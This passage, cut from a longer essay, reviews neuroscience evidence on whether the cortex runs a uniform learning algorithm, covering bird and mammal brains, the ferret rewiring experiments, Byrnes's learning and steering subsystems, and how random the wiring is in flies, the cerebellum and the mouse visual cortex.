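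Two other papers in *Science* the same year show that the answer may differ between cell types. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025) found that inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other cells, have strong similarities in birds and mammals in the DNA switches that control their genes. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Outside the hippocampal region, most excitatory types have diverged, but some in the bird's mesopallium resemble neurons in the deep layers of the cortex. The paper also found that two bird regions with different positions in the pallium become more alike in gene activity late in development. A cell's origin therefore does not always determine what it becomes,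 which weakens the assumption behind the argument for separate evolution.

If the circuits did evolve separately, they may be two versions of the same simple computation. Bird and bat wings are alike because aerodynamics limits which shapes can fly, and there might similarly be only a few good ways to learn from sensory signals. The six layers would then be one way to arrange the circuit rather than part of the algorithm, just as feathers are only one way to make a wing that can fly.

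But different mechanisms might also have produced similar behaviour. Many systems that process information would fit the description of a circuit with one station for input, one for combining signals and one for output. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tried to show a closer match with a mathematical model in which randomly connected networks grew in the order observed in each species. With suitable connection strengths, both networks developed similar spontaneous activity, but this doesn't show that they learn by the same rule. The developmental work also used chickens, not crows or parrots, so it doesn't show what further changes evolved in the birds that reason best. To show that the computation is the same, researchers would have to find that bird and mammal synapses change by the same rule and that the circuits use those changes in the same way.

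### Few cases, seen by one of the successes

Birds and mammals are also not fully independent cases, because their common ancestor already had a thalamus, a pallium and many of the same inhibitory cells. Octopuses are more independent, since their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, but their problem-solving is harder to compare with a crow's. A small number of cases can also match by chance. If half of all workable designs for an intelligent brain used repeated local circuits, two independent lineages would both have them a quarter of the time, even though such circuits were not necessary.

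Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a further problem with the human case in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must belong to a species in which it did. Even if only one in a million planets with apes ever produced scientists, every scientist would find that their own ancestors had evolved intelligence. The last step might also look quick to them, because a rare mutation, once it occurs, takes no longer to spread than a common one, and the planets where it hasn't occurred have no scientists to record the delay. The speed of human evolution is therefore reasonable evidence that the last step added little machinery, but poor evidence that the step was likely.

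The evidence from crows is less affected by this problem, because people could have existed and asked the question even if crows had never evolved. Crows' ability to reason suggests that a brain like that of our common ancestor could evolve to a crow's level without extraordinary luck. No living lineage other than ours has gone from that level to developing science, so the comparison provides much less evidence about how hard the remaining step was.

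## How uniform the cortex is, and what happens when its inputs are changed

Hypothesis C is that the cortex repeats a single circuit. A large part of the case for it is that layers are similar across the mammalian cortex, although some birds reason well without a six-layered cortex.

### Layers, columns and a standard circuit

Anatomists number the layers from the surface down. Layer 1 consists mostly of fibres. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 send signals mainly to other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, layer 5 sends signals to regions such as the brainstem and spinal cord, and layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus. Other connections run vertically through the layers and link cells into minicolumns, each about 30 to 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, with roughly a hundred neurons. Mountcastle's columns are about ten times as wide,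 so each would contain dozens of minicolumns.

In 1989 Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a standard circuit for this arrangement, based on recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Their "canonical microcircuit" has three groups of neurons: excitatory cells in the upper layers, excitatory cells in the deep layers, and inhibitory cells. The thalamus supplies only a weak signal. The excitatory cells amplify it by exciting one another, and the inhibitory cells keep the activity from growing out of control. A circuit like this could strengthen patterns in any kind of input, so it is a natural candidate for a circuit shared by the whole cortex. But the model only describes how signals flow, and two areas with the same flow could still learn by different rules.

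### Counting the neurons under a patch of cortex

If the cortex consists of copies of one circuit, patches of equal area on its surface might cover the same number of neurons. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, reported that this was nearly true. They cut slices 25 micrometres thick from the brains of mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and people, and counted every neuron in strips 30 micrometres wide that ran through the full depth of the cortex. In five areas, including those for movement and touch, the average was between 102 and 115 neurons per strip. The counts were similar even though the human cortex is much thicker than a mouse's, because its cells are further apart. The one exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many neurons per strip.

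The team counted only about 170 neurons per strip in one monkey's visual cortex, instead of 270. They then discovered that its slices had accidentally been cut 15 micrometres thick instead of 25, which gave them some reassurance about their method.

Each strip covers 750 square micrometres of surface, so 110 neurons per strip is about 147,000 per square millimetre. Rockel and colleagues also found that preparing a human brain for the microscope shrank it by 18% in each direction. Correcting for this reduces the figure to about 99,000.

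Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, disputed the result, finding that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across nine primate species and a tree shrew. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 experiments with modern sampling methods and confirmed the original counts.

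Both findings could be right, because the 1980 study and its replication sampled small patches of a few areas, which may miss variation elsewhere, while the 2008 study compared species by their averages over the whole cortex. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the cortex of one woman's right hemisphere into 101 slices and found that the number of neurons under a given area of surface varied three- to fourfold between regions. But the number of neurons rose with the volume of cortex in the same way everywhere except at the back of the brain, where the visual areas are. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* also describes a regular pattern, with neurons more densely packed towards the back of the cortex in all seven primate species examined, although the trend was statistically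 weak in one.

The cortex is therefore not exactly uniform, but the differences follow a pattern and do not rule out a shared learning algorithm. Equal neuron counts would not have proved that such an algorithm exists, because two artificial networks with the same number of units can learn in different ways.

### Cell types in the cortex and below it

Researchers can now compare cortical areas by their cell types, which they identify by grouping cells with similar patterns of gene activity. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from eight areas of the human cortex. They found all 24 broad classes of cell in every area. Even the motor cortex, which has no visible layer 4, contained some neurons of the class typical of that layer.

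The proportions varied widely. The layer 4 class made up 3% of excitatory neurons in one area and 30% in another. One class of layer 5 neurons, which sends signals out of the cortex, ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The primary visual cortex was again the exception, with several finer types of neuron found only there and a ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons more than double that of the other areas. Neurons also vary in shape. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022) cites studies of monkeys in which the signal-receiving branches of certain layer 3 neurons were simplest in the primary visual cortex and became more complex in areas further forward.

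A shared set of cell types makes a shared algorithm possible but doesn't require one, just as the same few electronic components can make a radio or a calculator. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a shared algorithm in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay he revised in 2026. Some older parts of the cortex have only three layers, and they merge gradually into the six-layered parts. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms could not blend like this, because no series of small, useful changes turns a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles. A learning algorithm, however, can keep working while its settings or the size of its layers change gradually.

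The argument works only if regions with intermediate anatomy also run intermediate algorithms. But chemical signals often spread gradually through developing tissue, which could blur the anatomical boundary between two areas even if they run different algorithms.

Neurons are more varied outside the cortex. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) sorts about 4 million cells from mouse brains into 5,322 clusters. The upper part of the brain has relatively few types of neuron, though they differ sharply from one another, and the lower part has many more. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023) also reports very high diversity in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. *A single-cell multi-omic atlas spanning the adult rhesus macaque brain* (2023) reports that macaque neurons are relatively alike within the cerebellum and within the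 striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, but quite varied in the cortex. So Minsky's picture of many different parts fits the lower brain best. Whether it also fits the cortex depends on how much the smaller differences within the cortex matter.

### One computation or a list of them

Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that these differences matter a lot. Decades of work had not produced agreement on what a single cortical computation would be. They suggested that the cortex has a varied set of basic operations, like the instructions built into a microprocessor, and that different areas combine them in different ways. Their candidates include recognising patterns, holding information in working memory, choosing between options and controlling which signals reach which area.

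Evolution could have produced such a set by copying a circuit and modifying the copies. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone compared cortical areas to hands and feet, which develop through related genetic programs but differ in ways that matter. He also pointed out that nobody yet had detailed wiring maps of several cortical areas to compare, and that an area's specialisations could be too fine to see with existing methods.

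In the same exchange, Marblestone separated three claims that people often confuse. The first is that all cortical areas process information in the same way from moment to moment. The second is that they share a learning rule but end up computing different things. The third is that they share only a way of communicating, and each area has its own specialised circuits and learning rules. He considered the third the most plausible and the first the least plausible.

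Marcus and colleagues argue mainly against a shared computation. Their argument is much weaker against a shared learning rule, because the same rule can train one artificial network to classify images and another to choose moves in a game. The list of operations could also be short. Marblestone told Karnofsky that he would call even 20 or 30 basic processes in the whole brain a small number, since researchers could realistically hope to understand all of them.

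### Vision in the auditory cortex

A more direct test is to give one cortical area the input that normally goes to another. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT did this with newborn ferrets, whose optic nerve fibres are still growing. The researchers destroyed one of the places where these fibres normally end and cut the connection from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

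Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) examined the auditory cortex after the ferrets had grown up. Many cells responded to edges at a particular angle, about as selectively as cells in a normal visual cortex. Cells that preferred similar angles lay together and formed an orientation map, but the map was less orderly than usual. Longer connections within the area were patchier than in a normal auditory cortex but less regular than in a visual one.

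Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one hemisphere, then trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal hemisphere could detect them. When the researchers then showed lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the light spout. They still did so after the researchers destroyed that hemisphere's remaining normal visual pathway, but not after the researchers also destroyed its auditory cortex. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, but they could not see stripes as fine as normal ferrets can.

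This is a long way from normal sight. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen calls the result astonishing but notes that the tests covered only very gross aspects of vision. Nobody showed that a ferret could recognise an object with its auditory cortex.

A rule of plasticity shared by the visual and auditory cortex is a simpler explanation of the ferret results than the idea that visual signals switched on a ready-made program for building a visual cortex, much as chemical signals determine what a stem cell becomes. Natural selection would not have kept such a program working in the auditory cortex, where it would never normally run. The ferret results are good evidence that two sensory areas organise themselves by similar rules, but little evidence about areas for planning or language.

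### Visual cortex without sight

People who have been blind from an early age provide a natural version of this experiment. Sadato and colleagues (1996) found that the primary visual cortex became active when such people read Braille by touch. To test whether this activity contributed to reading, Cohen and colleagues (1997) disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Blind readers then made more mistakes, but sighted people identifying raised letters by touch did not. Hamilton and colleagues (2000) described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

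In people born blind, some visual areas respond to language. Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that parts of their visual cortex were more active for sentences than for lists of unrelated words. Amedi and colleagues (2004) had found that magnetic pulses to the visual cortex made blind people worse at thinking of a verb to go with a noun, which suggests that this area helps them use language.

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer challenge the usual reading of such cases, arguing that a cortical area never takes on a really new function. On their account, the connections and the capacity are already there, and when the usual input disappears, ordinary learning strengthens what was previously too weak to notice. An experiment by Merabet and colleagues (2008) fits this account. Sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days while they learned Braille.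 By the fifth day, magnetic pulses to the visual cortex disrupted their reading, but a day after the blindfolds came off, the pulses no longer did so. New long-distance fibres could hardly have grown and disappeared so quickly, so touch signals must already have had a route to the visual cortex.

This critique weakens hypothesis C less than it might seem to. If all areas run the same algorithm, the visual cortex does not need a new one to process Braille, and it indeed had the capacity all along. The disagreement is about how broad that capacity is. Makin and Krakauer think that an inherited layout limits what each area can do at every age, including infancy. An area suited to fine spatial detail might easily help with patterns of dots, but it is harder to see why it would help with finding verbs unless its capacity is very broad.

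In mice, the visual areas of the cortex keep much of their identity without input from the eyes. *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (2024) compares normal mice with littermates whose eyes researchers had removed. The mix of cell types alone was still enough to match visual areas to the corresponding areas in normal brains. For the primary visual cortex, the score was 0.98 without eyes and 0.97 with them, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the mix had shifted slightly. *Tissueformer* (2026) used an artificial network to map the same brains from their cells, and the primary visual cortex covered 7.1 square millimetres in mice without eyes, compared with 9.0 in their littermates. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* reports a similar result for wiring. Ten days after mice lost their eyes at birth,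 connections within the cortex were broadly normal, except that cells linked to the touch and visual areas mingled at the border, where they normally stay apart.

According to the protomap hypothesis, genes mark out the cortical areas in advance, while according to the protocortex hypothesis, the areas start out alike and acquire their identities from their inputs. The results in mice are closer to the protomap, though inputs clearly adjust it. Still, a gene that marks the position of the visual cortex might do little more than guide the right fibres there. The results in ferrets suggest that what an area learns depends far more on which fibres reach it than on the genes that mark its position.

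### What forms without experience

Verhage and colleagues (2000) bred mice without Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need to release their chemical signals. No neuron in these mice could send an ordinary signal across a synapse at any point in development. Their brains still formed layers, major fibre pathways and normal-looking synapses. Neurons then died in large numbers, and the mice did not survive birth.

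Genes and chemical guidance can therefore build the basic architecture without learning. This counts against the idea that the brain's whole structure starts out random, but hypothesis B only needs the individual connections to start out random. The mice died before anyone could test whether their synapses would have supported useful behaviour, and much of the fine wiring in a mouse's cortex forms after birth.

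Innate knowledge of something specific, such as faces, would be harder to reconcile with hypotheses B and C. Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months with caregivers who wore masks, and found that the monkeys preferred faces before they had ever seen one. In a test of where they looked, the monkeys also noticed differences between individual faces, whether human or monkey. After a month of seeing the faces of only one species, they could tell those faces apart well but did poorly with the other species.

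Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised monkeys this way and scanned their brains. Normal monkeys have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces, in roughly the same places in each animal. The deprived monkeys had no such patches, but they had patches for other categories, including hands, which they had seen often. They also showed no preference for looking at faces, which contradicts Sugita's finding. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that face patches appear in consistent places because monkeys look straight at faces, so faces always stimulate the part of the visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze.

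Both studies used few animals, and it remains unclear whether monkeys are born with an interest in faces. But the scans show that a region can appear in the same place in every normal adult, as an inherited face module would, and still depend on experience. That weakens one of the most common arguments for hypothesis D.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

An interest in faces could be innate even if face patches are not, because the two might depend on different parts of the brain. Byrnes proposes a general division between a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and some associated regions, which together make up over 90% of the human brain by volume. He claims that it learns from scratch, meaning that its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random signals and becomes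 useful only through learning. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from birth, runs reflexes and instincts, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

In Byrnes's theory, learning from scratch still depends on genes, which supply the learning rules, the architecture and settings such as the speed of learning in each area. This is close to hypothesis B, and it doesn't by itself imply that the learning process is simple. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch. He also believes in cortical uniformity and argues that it supports his theory, because an algorithm that is the same everywhere could hardly produce both sight and planning unless each area learned its job.

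The steering subsystem can also change with experience, but usually in a few specific ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights a mouse has won and makes the mouse more aggressive with each win. Keeping that count takes perhaps one adjustable number, whereas a learning network may have millions.

The division allows innate behaviour to depend on learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The rest of its brain could find the right movements by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with a similar song. Deer mice might inherit their burrowing styles in a similar way, if each species finds a different shape of burrow satisfying, but nobody has shown this.

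Marblestone develops the idea in the magazine Asterisk. He thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the brain's remaining surprises are in its training signals. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution had to supply many intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play, exploration and the company of others. Beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and squirrels might find acorns especially interesting, even though their learning subsystems are much alike.

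Tying these signals to learned ideas is difficult, because genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent those ideas. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, for example, but the hypothalamus has no inborn concept of a scientist. Byrnes's solution, as Marblestone explains it, is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as laughing, crying or fleeing. Connections that help the prediction stay, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when it senses a hint of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles it. The assessor for laughter learns which patterns of thought come just before that response, and years later a joke can trigger it.

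A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which Marblestone also cites, shows how little innate content such a process might need. It starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. Objects that do this are usually hands, so the model learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what they are handling, so the model then learns, with the help of a face detector, to tell where someone is looking.

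For evidence, Marblestone points to the many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send training signals to different compartments of a learning centre. The cell types are suggestive, but these regions also control breathing, temperature, hunger, sleep and hormones, so much of their variety may have nothing to do with teaching the cortex. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated.

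If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, most of the brain's inherited complexity is in these training signals. We don't know how many of them general intelligence requires. Some people are born unable to feel pain and still reason normally, so general intelligence can develop without at least one major training signal.

### What would prove the two-part theory wrong

Byrnes's theory would fail if the cortex, striatum or cerebellum produced useful behaviour that it had not learned. To show this, researchers would need a behaviour that is present at the first opportunity, disappears when they silence one of those regions, and does not come from practice in the womb. Each condition is hard to establish. Newborns stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, not only at adults who stick out theirs, so the response may not be the imitation that several well-known books describe.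 A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. The brainstem also has its own circuits for vision and movement, including one in mice that detects an approaching bird and makes the animal run.

Some evidence favours Byrnes on this point. Panksepp and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex of newborn rats, and the rats still grew up to play-fight. Byrnes also cites a review in which Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. The closest thing to a counterexample is that rats have place cells, which are in the hippocampus, on their first trip outside the nest. These cells alone do not refute him, because a map is not useful until the animal has learned what is where. It would be much stronger evidence against him if a young rat relied on them to take a new short cut home on its first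 outing.

The claim that the cortex is uniform could be false even if the rest of the theory is true. The claim would be much weaker if researchers found two areas whose synapses change by different rules, and showed that each area learns its normal task badly under the other's rule. It would also be weaker if a rewired auditory cortex received good visual input for years and never learned to distinguish shapes, provided that the thalamus did not cause the failure.

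The claim about rewards leads to a different prediction. If most of what is specific to a species comes from its training signals, blocking one of those signals early in life should prevent the matching skill from developing but leave general learning intact. For example, a squirrel without its special interest in acorns should be bad at burying nuts but as good as any other squirrel at learning a maze. If such animals developed their usual skills anyway, or if the hypothalamus and brainstem sent the cortex only a handful of simple signals, most of the complexity would have to be somewhere else.

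## Whether the brain's wiring is random

Another of Byrnes's reasons for thinking that the cortex and cerebellum learn from scratch is that some of their wiring seems to be random. If cells connect at random, the activity of a given cell means something different in each animal. Other cells then cannot have evolved a built-in way to use that activity, so they have to learn how to use it.

Turing's unorganised machines started out with random connections throughout, whereas Byrnes expects randomness only on a small scale, in the choice among the few dozen partners within a cell's reach. Researchers can test such a claim by comparing a real wiring map with a null model, a set of artificial maps with the connections shuffled but some properties kept fixed, such as the number of inputs to each cell. The result depends on which properties they keep fixed, so the same circuit can look random against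 one null model and highly structured against another.

### How random wiring can help

Suppose an animal has six smell channels, A to F. One smell activates A, B and C, and a similar one activates A, B and D. The channels feed 2,000 cells, each taking input from three channels picked at random. There are 20 possible sets of three, so about 100 cells receive each set. Inhibition then silences every cell except those with the largest number of active inputs. Only the ABC cells fire for the first smell, and only the ABD cells fire for the second, so the two smells activate separate groups of cells even though they share two of their three channels.

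A readout cell adds up the signals from all 2,000 cells, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. When the first smell comes with food, a simple rule adds 1 to the weight of every cell that is firing. After one trial, the first smell produces a total of about 100 and the second produces 0. If the readout cell took its input directly from the six channels, the same rule would give totals of 3 and 2, which are much harder to tell apart.

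A direct readout cannot learn some tasks. Suppose the smells AB and CD mean food, while AC and BD do not. The two food smells together use each of the four channels once, and so do the other two. Both pairs therefore have the same combined total whatever the weights, so no threshold can separate the food smells from the others. With the 2,000 cells in between, AB activates the ABC, ABD, ABE and ABF cells, about 400 in all. After one trial with each food smell, AB and CD both give about 400, while AC and BD both give about 200, so a threshold can separate them.

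Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, and it works well only if few cells fire. If cells with two active inputs also responded to the original three-channel smells, each smell would activate half the layer, and 60% of those cells would respond to both smells. Each cell must also have few inputs. In *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017) modeled the cerebellum's input layer and found that sparse connections were essential for separating signals that tended to occur together.

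Separation makes it harder to generalise. If ABD is the smell of the same fruit a day later, the animal in the example has to learn about it from the beginning.

A designer could easily list every combination of six channels, but the 51 channels in a fruit fly's sense of smell allow about 2.3 million sets of five. The fly has only about 2,200 cells on each side of its brain to cover those sets. Choosing connections at random spreads the cells over the possible sets without instructions for each connection.

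An engineer would normally train the middle layer too. Byrnes suggests that evolution may have produced a fixed random layer instead because a simple rule can train one layer of synapses, whereas passing errors back through several layers of real neurons is complicated and perhaps impossible.

Reservoir computing, which Herbert Jaeger (2001) and Wolfgang Maass and colleagues (2002) developed independently, applies the same idea to signals that change over time. The cells in the middle also send signals to one another, so their activity depends on recent inputs as well as the current one:

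next state = f(W × current state + U × input)

output = V × state

W and U are fixed tables of random weights, and f keeps the activity within limits. Training adjusts only V, which is about as easy as fitting a straight line to data. Jaeger and Haas (2004) used a reservoir of 1,000 units to predict a chaotic signal about 2,400 times more accurately than earlier methods.

The reservoir does not have to be a network. In *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003), Fernando and Sojakka used motors to turn recordings of the words "zero" and "one" into ripples in a bucket of water. A camera filmed the surface, and a trained readout could distinguish the two words.

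Engineers still have to set the overall strength of the random connections so that the effects of past inputs fade gradually. The readout can use only the combinations already in the reservoir, while a network that trains its middle layers can create the ones it needs. This is one reason engineers rarely rely on fixed random layers for difficult tasks.

### The fruit fly's mushroom body

The mushroom body, where a fruit fly forms memories of smells, looks much like the example. About 150 projection neurons of 51 types carry signals to about 2,200 Kenyon cells. A Kenyon cell fires only when several of its inputs are active, and inhibition keeps most of the cells silent. Learning probably changes the synapses from Kenyon cells to about 44 output neurons.

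In *Random Convergence of Olfactory Inputs in the Drosophila Mushroom Body* (2013), Caron, Ruta and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells, each from a different fly, and identified about half of each cell's inputs. Some types of projection neuron connected to more Kenyon cells than others. Otherwise, the combinations of inputs were consistent with chance, since knowing one of a cell's inputs did not help to predict the rest.

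In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) used electron microscope images of one fly's whole brain to trace 1,356 Kenyon cells and identify the input to each of their 7,102 claws, the endings that grip the projection neurons' terminals. For the first null model, they reassigned every claw to a terminal picked at random from the whole input region, and repeated this 10,000 times. One group of projection neurons, nearly all of which respond mainly to food smells, supplied 1,916 claws in the real brain. That was 35% higher than the null model's prediction of 1,422, which had a standard deviation of 36. Inputs from this group also converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance.

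Zheng and colleagues then tried a null model in which each claw could connect only to one of its five nearest terminals. It predicted 1,891 claws for the food group, almost exactly the real number, and reproduced most of the tendency for food inputs to converge. The fibres that carry food smells lie close together, where certain kinds of Kenyon cell branch. So the fly's development determines which cells are within reach, and the choice among them looks close to random.

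This finding largely agrees with Byrnes's claim. The food group disappeared when Zheng and colleagues cut their data down to the size of Caron's sample, which explains why the earlier study missed it. A map of part of a second fly's brain contained a similar group, so the pattern is unlikely to be unique to one animal. Fly larvae show no such structure, but they have only about 100 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain.

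It is less clear whether the pattern helps the fly. In a simulation, the real wiring was worse at telling smells apart than fully random wiring, except when all the signals came through the food group and a second, similar group. Zheng and colleagues speculate that the mushroom body devotes extra cells to the smells that matter most, much as the retina packs its receptors most densely at the centre of gaze, but they have not tested this on living flies.

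Some Kenyon cells receive visual signals instead. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that these cells also sample their inputs at random, but from a restricted set. Of the 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals to the central brain, only 469 supply these cells, directly or indirectly. A description of the fly's wiring rules would have to include that restriction but could leave the final connections to chance.

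A random layer should mostly preserve the similarities between smells in its input. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* reports recordings of activity in which the mushroom body instead reorganises these similarities around the way odours occur in natural sources, and does so similarly in different flies. If this is right, the circuit has more order than is apparent from its individual connections. That order could come from the layout, the strength of the synapses or inhibition.

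### The cerebellum

Byrnes estimates that the human cerebellum has 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that these tiny cells separate patterns. Each granule cell combines signals from about four mossy fibres, which carry input into the cerebellum. Parallel fibres carry the granule cells' signals to large neurons called Purkinje cells, which act as the trainable readout. Later theories mostly assumed that the mixing was random.

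Even if each of a granule cell's four inputs could come from only 32 nearby terminals, listing the inputs of every granule cell would take 10^12 bits, more than 160 times what the genome can hold. But a short genetic rule could still bias the wiring, for example by making a cell less likely to connect to a fibre that already supplies its neighbour.

Electron microscopy has now revealed several biases of this kind, though not all in the same direction. *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) mapped part of a mouse's cerebellum and found selective and redundant patterns in both its input and output layers. Redundancy means that some cells share more connections than they would in a random network. In simulations, this made the circuit more resistant to noise and barely reduced the number of patterns it could represent.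 The example with six channels shows why some overlap would help. If noise silences channel C and activates D instead, none of the ABC cells fire and the readout's total drops from about 100 to 0. If cells with two active inputs could also fire, 60% of the cells that responded to the original smell would still respond.

*Structured Sampling of Molecularly Classified Mossy Fiber Inputs by Cerebellar Granule Cells*, however, found that granule cells in another mouse had fewer mossy fibres in common than expected by chance, given the positions of the cells. Some granule cells preferred one of two chemically distinct kinds of terminal, but the set of granule cells that each terminal supplied was consistent with random choice. The researchers suggest that the selection depends more on the granule cells, for example on how far their branches reach, than on the fibres.

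The evidence on the output side is just as mixed. *Developmental Connectomics of the Mouse Cerebellum* reports that neighbouring Purkinje cells share significantly fewer parallel fibres than chance would predict. But a preprint by Holtrup, Khajeh and Lee (2026), *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells*, found that these connections largely fit a model in which each forms independently within anatomical limits. Lee was also the senior researcher on the Nguyen study, so the disagreement is not simply between rival laboratories.

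The studies used different null models and examined different ages and pieces of tissue, so some of the conflict may disappear when researchers apply the same tests to all the maps. Completely random wiring looks unlikely in the input layer, but no one has established which departures from randomness are general. None of the reported biases comes close to a fixed circuit in which each granule cell has an assigned set of partners.

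### The cortex

A much larger mapping project, MICrONS, covered a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Because the map records both wiring and activity, researchers can test whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect.

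In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that excitatory neurons were more likely to connect if they preferred similar features, such as the same kind of edge or texture. This "like-to-like" pattern appeared within and between layers and visual areas, and it remained after the researchers allowed for how close the neurons' fibres came to each other. After the same adjustment, neurons that responded to the same part of the visual field were not more likely to connect.

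*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared 706 connected pairs of neurons, formed by 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving ones, with pairs whose fibres ran close together without forming a synapse. Both groups had an opportunity to connect, but the connected pairs had more similar preferences. Pairs with more similar preferences also formed more synapses for the same amount of overlap between their fibres. Distance alone therefore can't explain this wiring, although a null model based on distance explained most of the structure in the fly.

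That is good evidence that the adult cortex is not wired at random, but hypothesis B is about how the connections start out. The adult pattern could arise in at least two ways. Neurons with similar preferences are often active together, so a plasticity rule that strengthens connections between cells that are active together would produce the pattern from a random start. Development could also produce it without visual experience, since neurons that descend from the same parent cell tend to connect to each other and to prefer similar features. Ding and colleagues found that artificial networks with feedback connections developed a similar pattern when trained on a simple classification task. This makes the first explanation plausible but does not rule out the second.

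To separate them, researchers need to examine the wiring before and after experience. Ko and colleagues (2013) did this in young mice in *The emergence of functional microcircuits in visual cortex*, recording neurons' responses and then testing which neurons were connected. When the mice first opened their eyes, individual neurons already had clear preferences, but those with similar preferences were not yet more likely to connect. They became more likely to connect over the following days, while the overall rate of connection stayed about the same.

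Ko, Mrsic-Flogel and Hofer (2014) repeated the test on mice raised in the dark, and those mice developed the bias too, so vision isn't needed to start organising the wiring. It does refine the wiring, because the bias was weaker than normal when the researchers measured similarity by responses to natural films, and some connections that mice usually lose were still there. Neurons are spontaneously active even in the dark, so the same plasticity rule might have used that activity, or genes might have guided the change more directly. The connections were not organised by visual preference at first, but they could have followed some other pattern, such as linking neurons descended from the same parent cell.

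### Tsien's power of two

The neuroscientist Joe Tsien has proposed that the brain starts out with a precise mathematical order. Groups of neurons, which he calls cliques, supposedly cover every possible combination of a circuit's inputs:

number of cliques = 2^i − 1

Here i is the number of distinct inputs, and subtracting 1 removes the case in which none is present. For four foods there would be 15 cliques: four for single foods, six for pairs, four for sets of three and one for all four. *Brain Computation Is Organized via Power-of-Two-Based Permutation Logic* (Xie, Tsien and colleagues, 2016) reports such cliques in seven brain regions, based on recordings of neurons in mice and hamsters during experiences such as eating different foods. The cliques were still there in adult mice that lacked NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to change. Tsien's team concluded that the scheme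 is wired in during development.

ScienceAlert quoted the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof, who did not take part in the research, as calling the evidence "intriguing and suggestive" and the idea worth testing further. The idea has not become an accepted account of the brain's wiring, and the evidence for it is weaker than the formula suggests. Random mixing would also produce all 15 groups without a plan, because if each neuron had an independent one-in-two chance of responding to each food, every combination would be equally common. The receptor experiment does not rule out learning either, because the mice had most of these receptors early in life, and some kinds of plasticity work without them.

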